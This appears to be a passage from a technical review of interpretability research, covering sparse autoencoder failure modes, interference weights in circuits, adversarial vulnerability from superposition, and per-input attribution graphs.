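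The pentagon with squared length 1.447 and bias $-0.447$ shows what can go wrong. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ can use the five feature directions as its atoms and be scaled so that a feature active alone at value $x$ gets the coefficient $x$. This encoder reads any lone feature exactly, and it needs no bias because it only picks the largest of five projections.

Suppose feature 1 has a value of 0.25. Its atom gets the coefficient 0.25, but the network outputs zero for the feature because the bias removes every value below 0.309. Ablating the atom changes the activations but none of the outputs.

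When features 1 and 3 are both set to 1, the input looks exactly like feature 2 alone at 0.618. The encoder assigns 0.618 to atom 2 and zero to the others, and the reconstruction is perfect. The network also treats this input as feature 2. Ablating atom 2 sets every output to zero, whereas deleting feature 3 from the input would bring feature 1 back at full strength. The atom ablation correctly shows how the outputs depend on these activations, but not what would happen if feature 3 were missing from the input.

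### Shrinking and vanishing

Coefficients can also be too low even without a penalty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse SAEs with no biases, no penalty, and a decoder that is the transpose of the encoder. For features in antipodal pairs, one optimal solution uses the feature directions as atoms. The coefficients are then $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, the same readouts as in the toy model.

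In one example, feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 form an antipodal pair. The true values are $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$, but the SAE returns $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. Feature 3 disappears, and feature 2, the strongest on the input, now looks weaker than feature 1, which was the weakest.

Training can't correct this, because the reconstruction is already exact. Let $e = x - f$ be the error in the feature values. If the atoms equal the feature directions, the error in the activations is $We$, with the squared size

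$$\|We\|^2 = e^\top G\, e ,$$

where $G = W^\top W$ is the matrix of overlaps. The squared error in the feature values is $e^\top e$. In the example, $e = (0, 0.8, 0.8)$. The feature error is 1.28, but the activation error is zero because the two mistakes cancel. An SAE's reconstruction score therefore can't reveal an error of this kind, however large it is.

Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery is exact in the limit of extreme sparsity, when at most one feature is active and no overlaps are positive, which agrees with what we know about the filter. They claim more in their general theorem, which extends the optimal solution from antipodal pairs to polygons, but this can't hold for every dictionary size. When features 1 and 2 of the 120° code are both 1, atoms along the feature directions get coefficients of $\tfrac12$ each and reconstruct only half the activation vector. Four atoms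 along the positive and negative axes reconstruct all of it. So if there is a spare atom and no pressure towards sparsity, the best dictionary for the triangle doesn't contain the features at all.

### Why one projection and a threshold aren't enough

A standard encoder computes each coefficient in one pass, from a single projection of the activations. Researchers call this amortised inference because the encoder learns one rule during training and applies it to every input. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argued that such a simple encoder can't recover sparse features optimally. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's result falls short of the best sparse code for the same activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines this gap formally.

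Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, assume that each feature is independently present or absent, and that the activations are the sum of the present features' directions plus Gaussian noise. They prove that if a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, no function of a single projection of the activations gives the exact probability that the feature is present.

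For two features, the proof is based on how the log-odds of feature 1 change with the activations. One part of the evidence always grows along feature 1's direction. The other part corrects for the chance that feature 2 produced the same activations, and it changes quickly where feature 2 is in doubt but hardly at all where feature 2 is clearly present or absent. The direction in which the log-odds rise fastest therefore differs from input to input, so the log-odds can't be a function of one projection, for which that direction is always the same.

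The result covers ReLU encoders and several variants with learned or fixed thresholds. It doesn't cover TopK, where a coefficient also depends on the other projections. It also doesn't cover antipodal pairs, because their directions are parallel. If nothing else overlaps with such a pair, all the evidence about its two features lies on one line, so a more elaborate encoder would have no extra information to use.

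Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. Each has a prior probability of 10 percent. Rain also wets the roof, but the sprinkler doesn't. A wet roof makes rain likely, and since rain accounts for the wet lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely. This is called explaining away. The table gives the probabilities for a wet lawn with the roof in two different states.

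| | Roof half wet: rain | Roof half wet: sprinkler | Roof wet: rain | Roof wet: sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 29% | 29% | 96% | 3.3% |
| Iterative inference | 23% | 23% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Best single projections | 22% | 14% | 96% | 6.4% |

The single projection for the sprinkler has to use one fixed weight for the roof. The best such weight makes the sprinkler's probability too low when the roof is ambiguous and too high when the roof is wet.

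Iterative inference instead starts from a guess and revises each probability in the light of the others. With noise of variance 1, the probabilities $r_i$ settle where

$$\operatorname{logit} r_i = \operatorname{logit} \pi_i + d_i \cdot h - \tfrac12\|d_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the prior probability, $d_i$ is the atom, and the logit converts a probability into log-odds. The final sum accounts for explaining away. If two atoms overlap positively, belief in one lowers belief in the other. In the example, near-certainty about rain lowers the sprinkler's log-odds by 3.5, which reduces its probability from 41 percent to 2 percent. If the overlap is negative, belief in one feature raises belief in the other, because one may be cancelling the other's signal.

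### How much iterative inference helps

Vafaii and colleagues built this update into BeFOND, a dictionary-learning method without an encoder. They tested it with a dictionary of 4,096 atoms on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, varying the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. They scored it by the average alignment between learned and true directions, where 1 is perfect.

At 256 dimensions, a version of BeFOND without interactions between atoms scored 0.281. Restoring the suppressive interactions raised the score to 0.686. Restoring only the excitatory ones, between atoms with negative overlap, left it at 0.283 and activated nearly every atom in the dictionary on the test inputs. These comparisons come from one random seed. The score of 0.281 reflects BeFOND's dependence on its interactions and shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary encoders, since two conventional SAEs,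 BatchTopK and JumpReLU, averaged 0.49 and 0.56 at the same width. BeFOND had the highest score at every width, and its lead grew as the features became more crowded.

Part of that lead may come from BeFOND's rule for updating its atoms, which compensates for how rarely a feature occurs. Ordinary training learns rare features slowly. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated inference from dictionary learning more directly. They found that SAEs recovered features poorly when tested on combinations that never occurred in training. Replacing the encoder with an iterative solver on the same dictionary didn't close the gap, and the dictionary's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. The same solver recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true feature directions.

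So a better encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary. But the two problems are hard to separate, because when an encoder incorrectly identifies which features are present, the dictionary's atoms also get the wrong updates during training.

Vafaii and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. With about 524,000 atoms, BeFOND scored 0.854 for leaving other attributes alone, compared with 0.776 for BatchTopK, and it was also better at changing the intended attribute. Another iterative method, which used a standard optimiser for the dictionary, did worse overall than BatchTopK. With the current code, BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

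### An audit of atoms by intervention

When researchers know the true features, they usually count a feature as recovered if some atom points in nearly the same direction. This compares the feature only with the decoder. Bal's July 2026 audit tested whether the atom is ever active when the feature is present, which depends on the encoder.

The toy model had 32 features in 8 dimensions, and each feature was present on 5 percent of inputs. Each was 0.9 times as important as the one before. The trained model represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the activations and matched each feature to the atom with the largest absolute cosine. A feature counted as recovered if that cosine was at least 0.90.

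Over three training runs, SAEs with $k = 4$ recovered all 22 features. SAEs with $k = 13$ recovered only 11 percent of them, even though their reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. On average, only 1.1 of the well-represented features are present at a time. An SAE that can use 13 atoms for an eight-dimensional vector can reconstruct it in many ways unrelated to those features.

To test ablation, Bal presented each feature alone on 500 inputs, set the matched atom's coefficient to zero, and passed the decoded activations through the toy model's output ReLU. The specificity of an ablation is the drop in the feature's own output divided by the average movement of all the other outputs. In the steering test, Bal switched the atom on while the feature was absent. An atom counts as causally inert if it is inactive on all 500 inputs that contain its feature.

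Bal later repeated the audit with a fully deterministic pipeline, one SAE for each $k$, with these results:

| | $k = 4$ | $k = 13$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| 95% interval | 107.0–167.4 | 22.0–105.9 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

The medians include a few recovered features outside the 22. On a different operating system, the counts for $k = 13$ became 19 recovered and 4 inert, because one feature was close to both the cosine bar and the TopK cut-off.

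The paper's headline figure, given in the abstract, is much higher but misleading: up to 77 percent of features that pass the recovery bar are inert. It comes from the original audit of a $k = 13$ SAE, in which 17 of 22 matched atoms never fired, but only one of those 17 matches had a cosine above 0.90. In the re-run, the $k = 13$ SAE also went from recovering about a tenth of the features to recovering most of them. Bal attributes the shift in the counts to training that converged to different weights. That is plausible, but it means that we can learn little about one such SAE from another.

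### One atom for two opposite features

The inert matches in the good SAE are more informative than the percentages because their cosines were almost perfect (0.9997 and 0.9998). Both matches came from antipodal pairs. The directions of features 1 and 8 had a cosine of $-0.9998$, and the matching procedure assigned both to atom 78.

Atom 78 points along feature 1. When feature 1 is present, the projection onto the atom is positive, the encoder keeps it, and ablating the atom removes feature 1 with a specificity of 535. When only feature 8 is present, the activations point the opposite way, so the projection is negative and the ReLU after the TopK selection sets it to zero. Because the atom's activation is already zero, ablating it has a measured effect of exactly zero on feature 8.

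Steering bypasses the encoder. If we force the coefficient of atom 78 to a negative number, which the encoder could never produce, the decoder adds a vector that points along feature 8, and the output for feature 8 rises with a specificity of 310. Features 0 and 5 behaved the same way with atom 22, and so did three pairs in the $k = 13$ SAE. We would conclude from steering that atoms 22 and 78 control features 5 and 8, even though we would conclude from ablation that they have no bearing on those features.

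Bal calls such features unmonitorable through their atoms and argues that better training can't fix this, because the SAE has learned one atom per shared axis. The paper doesn't report whether another atom fires for feature 8, but a rough calculation suggests that one does. If an SAE ignores a feature of length 1 that is present on 5 percent of inputs, its average squared error rises by about $0.05 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.017$. Ignoring two such features would add 0.033, but the $k = 4$ SAEs in the earlier runs had a total error of only 0.011. Feature 8 may well have its own atom, with a marginally lower absolute cosine than atom 78. If so, the problem is matching by absolute cosine, and anyone who used the match to decide which atom to watch would still choose the wrong one.

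The audit is a single-author preprint, and the re-run used one seed. It presented features only one at a time, so it didn't test what happens when both features in a pair are present.

Bal also checked a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true feature directions are unknown, so Bal estimated each one as the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, and counted a concept as recovered if an atom's cosine with that estimate reached 0.5. Seven concepts passed, one of them with an inert atom. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true rate of inert atoms anywhere from under 1 percent to 58 percent. The median ablation specificity was only 1.63, so ablating an atom affected its own concept's words little more than those of other concepts. One atom was the nearest match for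 eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Antipodal features could cause this overlap, but so could crude estimates of the concept directions.

### What a better dictionary could repair

Inert atoms look fixable. An SAE can give each member of an antipodal pair its own atom, with researchers requiring matches to have the right sign, or it can use one atom for both members and allow negative coefficients. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built an SAE of the second kind in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and tested it on two language models. With half as many atoms as a conventional SAE, it reconstructed the activations about as well and left far fewer atoms unused. Increasing and decreasing a signed atom's coefficient had opposite effects, but pairs of opposite atoms in a conventional SAE did not have opposite effects.

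A blinded review found that the two sides of a signed atom rarely had opposite meanings that a person could name. We would expect this if antipodal pairs consist of unrelated features. For example, an atom might represent "in French" on its positive side and "mentions a dog" on its negative side.

Neither separate atoms nor a signed atom can recover both features of an antipodal pair when both are present. If their values are $(1, 0.6)$, the activation is their difference, 0.4. Separate atoms get the coefficients 0.4 and 0, and a signed atom gets 0.4. Ablating the active atom sets both outputs to zero, whereas deleting feature 1 would raise feature 2's output from 0 to 0.6. Iterative inference could do better only if other dimensions also carried information about the features. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that many features share, but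 no weighting can recover both values if the activation contains only their difference.

Even if a dictionary returned the exact directions and the exact values, 1 and 0.6, deleting either feature would still raise the network's output for the other by 0.6, because the network would still apply its threshold to their sum.

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, found threshold-like responses in a trained network that reconstructs 3D objects. They used an SAE to estimate how strongly a feature was present, then subtracted its contribution from the network's own activations in steps of 5 percent, for 848,000 object-feature pairs. The reconstruction error typically followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The SAE's encoder ran only once, before the subtraction, so its thresholds can't explain the curve. Removing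 half of a feature's contribution in this network may have almost no effect or almost the same effect as removing all of it, depending on how far the contribution was from the steep part of the curve.

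## Separating real connections from interference in a circuit's weights

To read a circuit, researchers need to know how strongly each feature affects the features that the network computes from it. They multiply the network's weights along the path between two features and call the result a virtual weight. This path usually runs through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, so the virtual weights contain interference even when the dictionary has the exact feature directions.

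The toy model is the simplest example. Its task is to copy each feature to its own output, which requires a connection of strength 1 from each feature to itself and no others. Written as a matrix, this circuit is the identity. The trained network's virtual weights are

$$U = W^\top W ,$$

the matrix of overlaps that we called $G$ before, where $U_{ij}$ now stands for the connection from feature $j$ to output $i$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the identity has rank 100 and $U$ has rank 20 at most, so the two can't be equal. If all directions have length 1, the overlap bound implies that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least 400, compared with 100 for the diagonal. Measured this way, at least four fifths of $U$ consists of connections that copying doesn't need.

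Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that trained networks noisily simulate larger, sparser networks in which features don't interfere. On this view, the weights of the larger network are the circuit we want to read, and squeezing them into fewer dimensions adds spurious connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2025. They describe the note as "very preliminary" and ask readers to treat it like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting.

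### Two definitions

The first definition compares each virtual weight with an ideal one, which is the weight the circuit would have if features didn't need to share dimensions:

$$U_{ij} = U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij} + U^{\text{interference}}_{ij} .$$

The second definition looks at what each weight does for the network's performance. Set one virtual weight to zero, leave the others alone, and measure the change in the loss:

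$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U) .$$

If the loss rises, the weight is real. If it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

The two definitions can disagree. In the pentagon with squared length 1.447, the weight from a feature to its own output should ideally be 1, so the extra 0.447 is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the whole weight is real, because deleting it would raise the loss. The definitions also disagree about correlated features. When two features are always equal and share one dimension, each cross-weight is $\tfrac12$ and supplies half of the correct output. It is interference under the first definition, because a copying circuit has no such connection, but real under the second, because deleting it raises the loss.

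The first definition requires finding the ideal weights. One approach is to train the virtual weights directly, without the narrow layer. Olah and colleagues expect this to remove the interference, but they list several complications. Learned features usually mix a few meanings, which makes some interference weights slightly useful to the network, so training needs a small penalty to remove them. Training might also change the features or add connections that the original network never had. Olah and colleagues suggest learning a mask instead, which can only delete weights.

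### What two training runs agree on

The note's first experiment used a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was present on 2 percent of inputs. The researchers stopped training early because the result then looked more like a real language model. They trained a second copy from a different random seed and plotted each of its weights against the same weight in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights were unrelated because each run had arranged the features differently. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

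One simple test is therefore to keep whatever two runs agree on. But if the data are correlated, two runs can also agree on interference. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found this in networks that squeezed seven classes into two dimensions. The arrangement of the classes varied widely between seeds when the inputs were independent. But when the classes were correlated in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to occur together, every seed produced nearly the same arrangement and therefore nearly the same interference.

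In the copying task, size alone is enough to tell most real weights from interference. Real weights are close to 1, and the overlap bound implies that interference weights have a typical size of about 0.2. The two are harder to separate in real networks. Olah and colleagues point out that in an earlier study of a one-layer language model, the feature for base64 text (data encoded as strings of letters and digits) had real and interference weights of similar size.

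To reproduce this overlap, they replaced the identity with a random circuit, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, and trained a narrow network to imitate it:

$$y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}\, x + b) .$$

The network had 128 features in 16 dimensions, each present on 30 percent of inputs. The matrix $A$ consisted of eight blocks, so features connected only within their own block, and only a tenth of the entries in each block were nonzero. This left about 200 real connections among the 16,384 virtual weights. The real connections ranged in strength from 0 to 1, and many were no larger than the interference.

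The researchers had to search for this set-up. With other choices of $A$, either two runs settled on the same arrangement or the real and interference weights were easy to tell apart. Even the version they chose lost its realistic pattern when they trained it to convergence. The set-up shows that real and interference weights can overlap in size, but not how much they overlap in a large language model.

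### Deleting weights from the pair and the pentagon

The two small codes from earlier sections show what deleting interference weights would do. The numbers are calculated, not measured in trained networks with edited weights.

For the antipodal pair,

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, the original network's total squared error is $2p^2$, because the two features cancel when both are present.

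| Deleted weight | Error of output 1 | Error of output 2 | Total | Total at $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p^2$ | $p^2$ | $2p^2$ | 0.005 |
| Feature 2 to output 1 | 0 | $p^2$ | $p^2$ | 0.0025 |
| Both cross-weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 to output 1 | $p$ | $p^2$ | $p + p^2$ | 0.0525 |

Deleting one cross-weight halves the error, and deleting both makes the circuit exact. The second definition therefore classifies all four weights correctly, even though they have the same size. But the cleaned circuit no longer fits into the original network, because deleting even one cross-weight gives the matrix rank 2, and a single dimension can only implement a matrix of rank 1.

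In the pentagon, deleting weights isn't enough. Take the calibration that is exact for a single feature at value 1, with a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of $-0.447$, and delete all 20 cross-weights. Features no longer hide one another. Features 1 and 3 at value 1, which the network confused with feature 2, now both have the correct output. But each output is still

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1.447x - 0.447) ,$$

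so values below 0.309 still come out as zero, just as they did when we removed all the other features.

The trained pentagon of Chen and colleagues lets some false readings through, so the deletion lowers its error on inputs with one feature from 0.016 to 0.011. The remaining error comes entirely from the bias and the excess length. To read such a circuit correctly, we need new thresholds and gains as well as fewer connections.

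The same pentagon shows why the effects of deleting weights one at a time may not add up to the effect of deleting them together. Suppose features 1 and 4 are both at value 1. Feature 1 pushes the readout of its neighbour, feature 2, up and feature 4 pushes it down, so the output for feature 2 is correctly zero. If we delete only the weight from feature 4, feature 2 gets a false reading of 0.141, because that weight was suppressing the interference from feature 1. If we also delete the weight from feature 1, the output returns to zero.

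### Why nobody tests every weight

The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues write that Anthropic's current feature dictionaries contain tens of millions of features, and worry that billions will eventually be necessary. Ten million features give $10^{14}$ possible connections. To apply the first definition, researchers would have to store and train matrices of this size. To apply the second, they would have to delete each weight and measure the loss, which would take about 3,000 years at a thousand deletions per second.

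The note therefore compares four substitutes that take less compute. The simplest treats large weights as real. Expected attribution picks out weights with a large average effect, and target-weighted attribution counts effects on strongly active targets more heavily. The fourth measures how often a weight has any effect. The researchers used the loss test as the correct answer, calling a weight real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

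These substitutes miss many of the real weights if every real weight counts equally. They look much more promising when each weight counts in proportion to how much it lowers the loss, because the weights they miss tend to lower it only a little. This score adds up the effects of deleting weights one at a time, so it ignores interactions like the one in the pentagon. The loss test is still practical for a small sample of weights in a real model, and Olah and colleagues propose using such samples to check the substitutes.

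Weight size is an even worse guide to which connections are real when the data is correlated. Another model in the note had two sets of 100 features, with only one set active on any input. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. These large negative weights usually have no effect, because they lower the readout of a feature that is already absent, and the ReLU sets negative readouts to zero.

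### An interference weight in a language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss test to a trained transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It had one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They described its neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a sparse replacement for a layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. They then wrote out every connection between tokens (the words and word pieces the model reads), positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

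The clearest case is the direct connection from the token "IN" to the model's next-token scores. The largest weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of the connection are tokens rather than learned features, so a faulty dictionary can't explain the weight.

A short formula shows why this weight is harmful but survives training. Suppose a weight adds $w$ to the score of a token, and the model gives that token the probability $q$. If the next token is a different one, deleting the weight changes the loss by

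$$\log\bigl(1 - q(1 - e^{-w})\bigr) ,$$

which is negative for any positive $w$. If the next token is the one that the weight favours, the change is larger by $w$. After "IN", this second case never occurs for "utions", so deleting the weight can only help. But it helps very little, because other parts of the network push "utions" down. With $w = 3$ and $q$ at one in a million, for example, the loss falls by less than a millionth.

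Turner and colleagues call the change in loss a weight's helpfulness. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers had to average over a billion tokens to measure helpfulness reliably. With the formula, this takes little compute for connections to outputs, but they could test only a sample of the other weights. For the full set, they used effectiveness, which measures how much a weight changes the output probabilities, whether the change helps or hurts. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN".

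Sorting virtual weights by effectiveness works better than sorting them by size. Removing the least effective 70 percent of all virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. At every percentage, removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss more.

Sorting weights by effectiveness doesn't cleanly separate real connections from interference. One feature responded mainly to the ends of words in European languages, yet its largest weights connected it to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights were already helpful, and sorting changed almost nothing.

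Another shortcut, ignoring connections whose target is inactive, can discard real connections as well as interference. It works in the antipodal pair, where output 1 is always zero when feature 2 is present, so we would correctly discard the cross-weight. But a real inhibitory connection also switches its target off, so we would also discard the weights that stop a banana feature from responding to duck bills. Turner and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the target's output without the weight, to check whether the target would otherwise have been active.

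Large weights can also be misleading when their effects cancel out. One feature that fired on line breaks in computer code had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on position. But attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, supplied nearly the opposite position signal, so the two added up to an almost constant bias. Attention to code-like tokens determined when the feature fired, together with negative weights that kept it from firing on other kinds of whitespace.

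Even after this filtering, the circuit is too large to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 percent were helpful on average, though many only barely. Keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would take about 2.4 percent of the weights, or some 8 million connections, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better scoring rule would not shrink the circuit much, but that a different set of basic units might. For example, a rule that links all word endings to all word beginnings takes a huge number of connections between individual tokens, but only one between two suitable groups of tokens.

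### One weight that serves two circuits

So far we have assumed that a network's weights are a sum of parts, one for each real connection. If this were true, methods from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from a few linear measurements, might recover the ideal weights. Olah and colleagues argue that the assumption may be wrong.

In their example, a circuit must multiply each of two features by 2. A wide network uses two weights of 2, one for each feature. If the features are instead stored as an antipodal pair, the activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and a single weight of 2 is enough for both. It turns the activation into $2x_1 - 2x_2$, and the ReLU readouts return $2x_1$ or $2x_2$, depending on which feature is present.

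Adding the two original weights would give 4, which is too much. Splitting the shared weight into 1 for each feature doesn't work either, because removing feature 1's share would leave feature 2 multiplied by 1 instead of 2. In this case the shared weight is the maximum of the two original weights, and a maximum isn't a linear function. Olah and colleagues think something similar may hold more generally, apart from complications with signs.

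One could treat the shared weight as a single component, as some parameter decomposition methods would. That seems reasonable here, where the sharing is perfect. In other arrangements, features share their weights only partly and need different values. According to the note, this happens in the model with 128 features.

### Can researchers ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues think that whether an analysis can ignore interference weights depends on its purpose. These weights don't contribute to what the network learned to do, and on average they leave the loss unchanged or raise it. Someone who wants to know whether a model has learned a harmful goal might therefore study only the real weights. The researchers consider it quite likely that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, can largely ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced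 and write that the claim needs serious scrutiny. If it is false, they suggest, analyzing whole networks may not be possible.

In Turner and colleagues' sample from a small language model, the total benefit of the helpful weights on ordinary text was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. But this is an average, and the loss test can miss connections that matter on rare inputs. In the antipodal pair, deleting a real weight raises the loss by $p - p^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is present. If that fraction is below one in 10,000, the increase falls below the note's cut-off of 0.0001, and the test discards the feature's real connection to its own output. A rarely used harmful behaviour could disappear from the cleaned circuit in the same way.

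Interference weights that have little effect on average can have a large effect when an attacker chooses the input. If the feature directions have length 1 and meet the overlap bound, each row of $U$ has length $\sqrt{n/m}$. An attacker who can change the feature values by a vector of length $\varepsilon$ can then move any readout by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/m}$, compared with up to $\varepsilon$ in the cleaned circuit.

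In the example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, twenty features at value 1 form an input of length 4.5. If an attacker can raise or lower any feature's value, a change a tenth of that length can raise the readout of an absent feature by 1.4. The bias of $-0.26$ suits typical interference of 0.13 but is too small to filter this out. Without the interference weights, a change of the same size could raise the readout by only 0.45.

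### Evidence from adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer, even though a person would still give the right one. Stevinson and colleagues studied them in a setting where the link to virtual weights is easy to see. Each input to their network is evidence for one class, and the network should choose the class with the most evidence. The information passes through a narrow linear layer, so the class scores are $z = Ux$. To make class $k$ win over class $j$, the most efficient change to the input is proportional to

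$$U_k - U_j ,$$

the difference between two rows of virtual weights.

In a clean circuit, this difference involves only the evidence for the two classes, and a change large enough to switch the answer also makes the new answer correct. Interference weights let the attacker also use inputs unrelated to either class. In a calculation for seven classes spread evenly in a plane, the best attack from one class to its neighbour puts 89 percent of its squared size into evidence for the other five.

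Attacks found by following the loss gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. The arrangement also affected how often an attack on one network worked on another. Between networks trained on independent inputs, 5 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 98 percent when cyclic correlations in the inputs made the arrangements nearly identical.

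Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer. The wide classifiers remained vulnerable for other reasons. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only cause.

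Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, and possibly the main one. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, making the features rarer in each successive model to increase superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. They don't explain the dip. A likely reason is that each readout in a pair receives interference from only one other feature, so an attacker can't add up many small contributions.

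They also tested the opposite direction with adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. It made the models more robust and reduced their superposition. In the models they compared in detail, average interference was about half as large as without adversarial training.

For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 adversarially trained at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better with the same number of active atoms. They interpret this as less superposition and can think of no other explanation. But robust networks may ignore fine detail in images, which could make their activations easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

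Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They measured superposition by how evenly a network's activity spreads over the atoms of a sparse autoencoder, and converted this into an effective number of features. Under adversarial training, small networks and networks trained on ten-class tasks tended to lose up to 60 percent of their effective features. Large networks and networks trained on two-class tasks tended to gain them, up to twice the original number, while becoming more robust. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the early layers lost features and the late layers gained up to four times as many.

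This is good evidence against a simple rule that more robustness means less superposition. It is weaker evidence about interference weights, because the measure ignores how much the atoms' directions overlap. A network could represent more features and still arrange them so that an attacker has less interference to exploit, as with the antipodal pairs of Gorton and Lewis. Bereska and colleagues also caution that the counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder and are useful mainly for comparisons.

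Adversarial training may reduce superposition in toy models by making the network drop some features altogether. In the single-author preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested this with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while models with ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsities.

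This result is less surprising given the size of the attacks. Elimadi set it at a tenth of the average input length, and almost all of that length comes from the strong features. By the stated settings, an attack was at least four times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take, so it could erase or fake any weak feature. Keeping features that the attacker could overwrite would have helped the network little. In such a case, adversarial training removes interference weights by removing the real connections that came with them.

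## What feature-level circuit graphs leave out

Researchers can avoid most interference weights by tracing a circuit on one input at a time. A weight has an effect only if its source feature is active, and few features are active on any one input. Attribution graphs use this by showing how the active features influence one another and the output on a single input. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their primary motivation for studying these graphs. But the graphs omit any feature that a threshold has kept inactive, and an ablation can make such a feature active.

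### Building a graph for one input

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller research model with 18 layers. Both models alternate between attention and blocks of neurons. The researchers replaced the neuron blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block at that layer and at every later layer.

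Each transcoder feature has its own threshold. The feature's value equals the readout if the readout is above the threshold, and is zero otherwise. This function is a JumpReLU.

When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced every neuron block, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts, because errors build up from layer to layer. The researchers therefore make a separate version for each prompt, which matches the original model exactly:

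1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which its normalization steps divide the activations. Both stay fixed from then on.
2. They compute the transcoder's features, compare its output with the true output of each neuron block, and add the difference back as a constant.
3. They draw a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each of these error constants, and each likely next token.
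4. They connect the nodes with edges. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the value of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight on this prompt, including paths through the fixed attention patterns.
5. They prune the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. By default, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

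Before pruning, each active feature's readout is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, because the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds.

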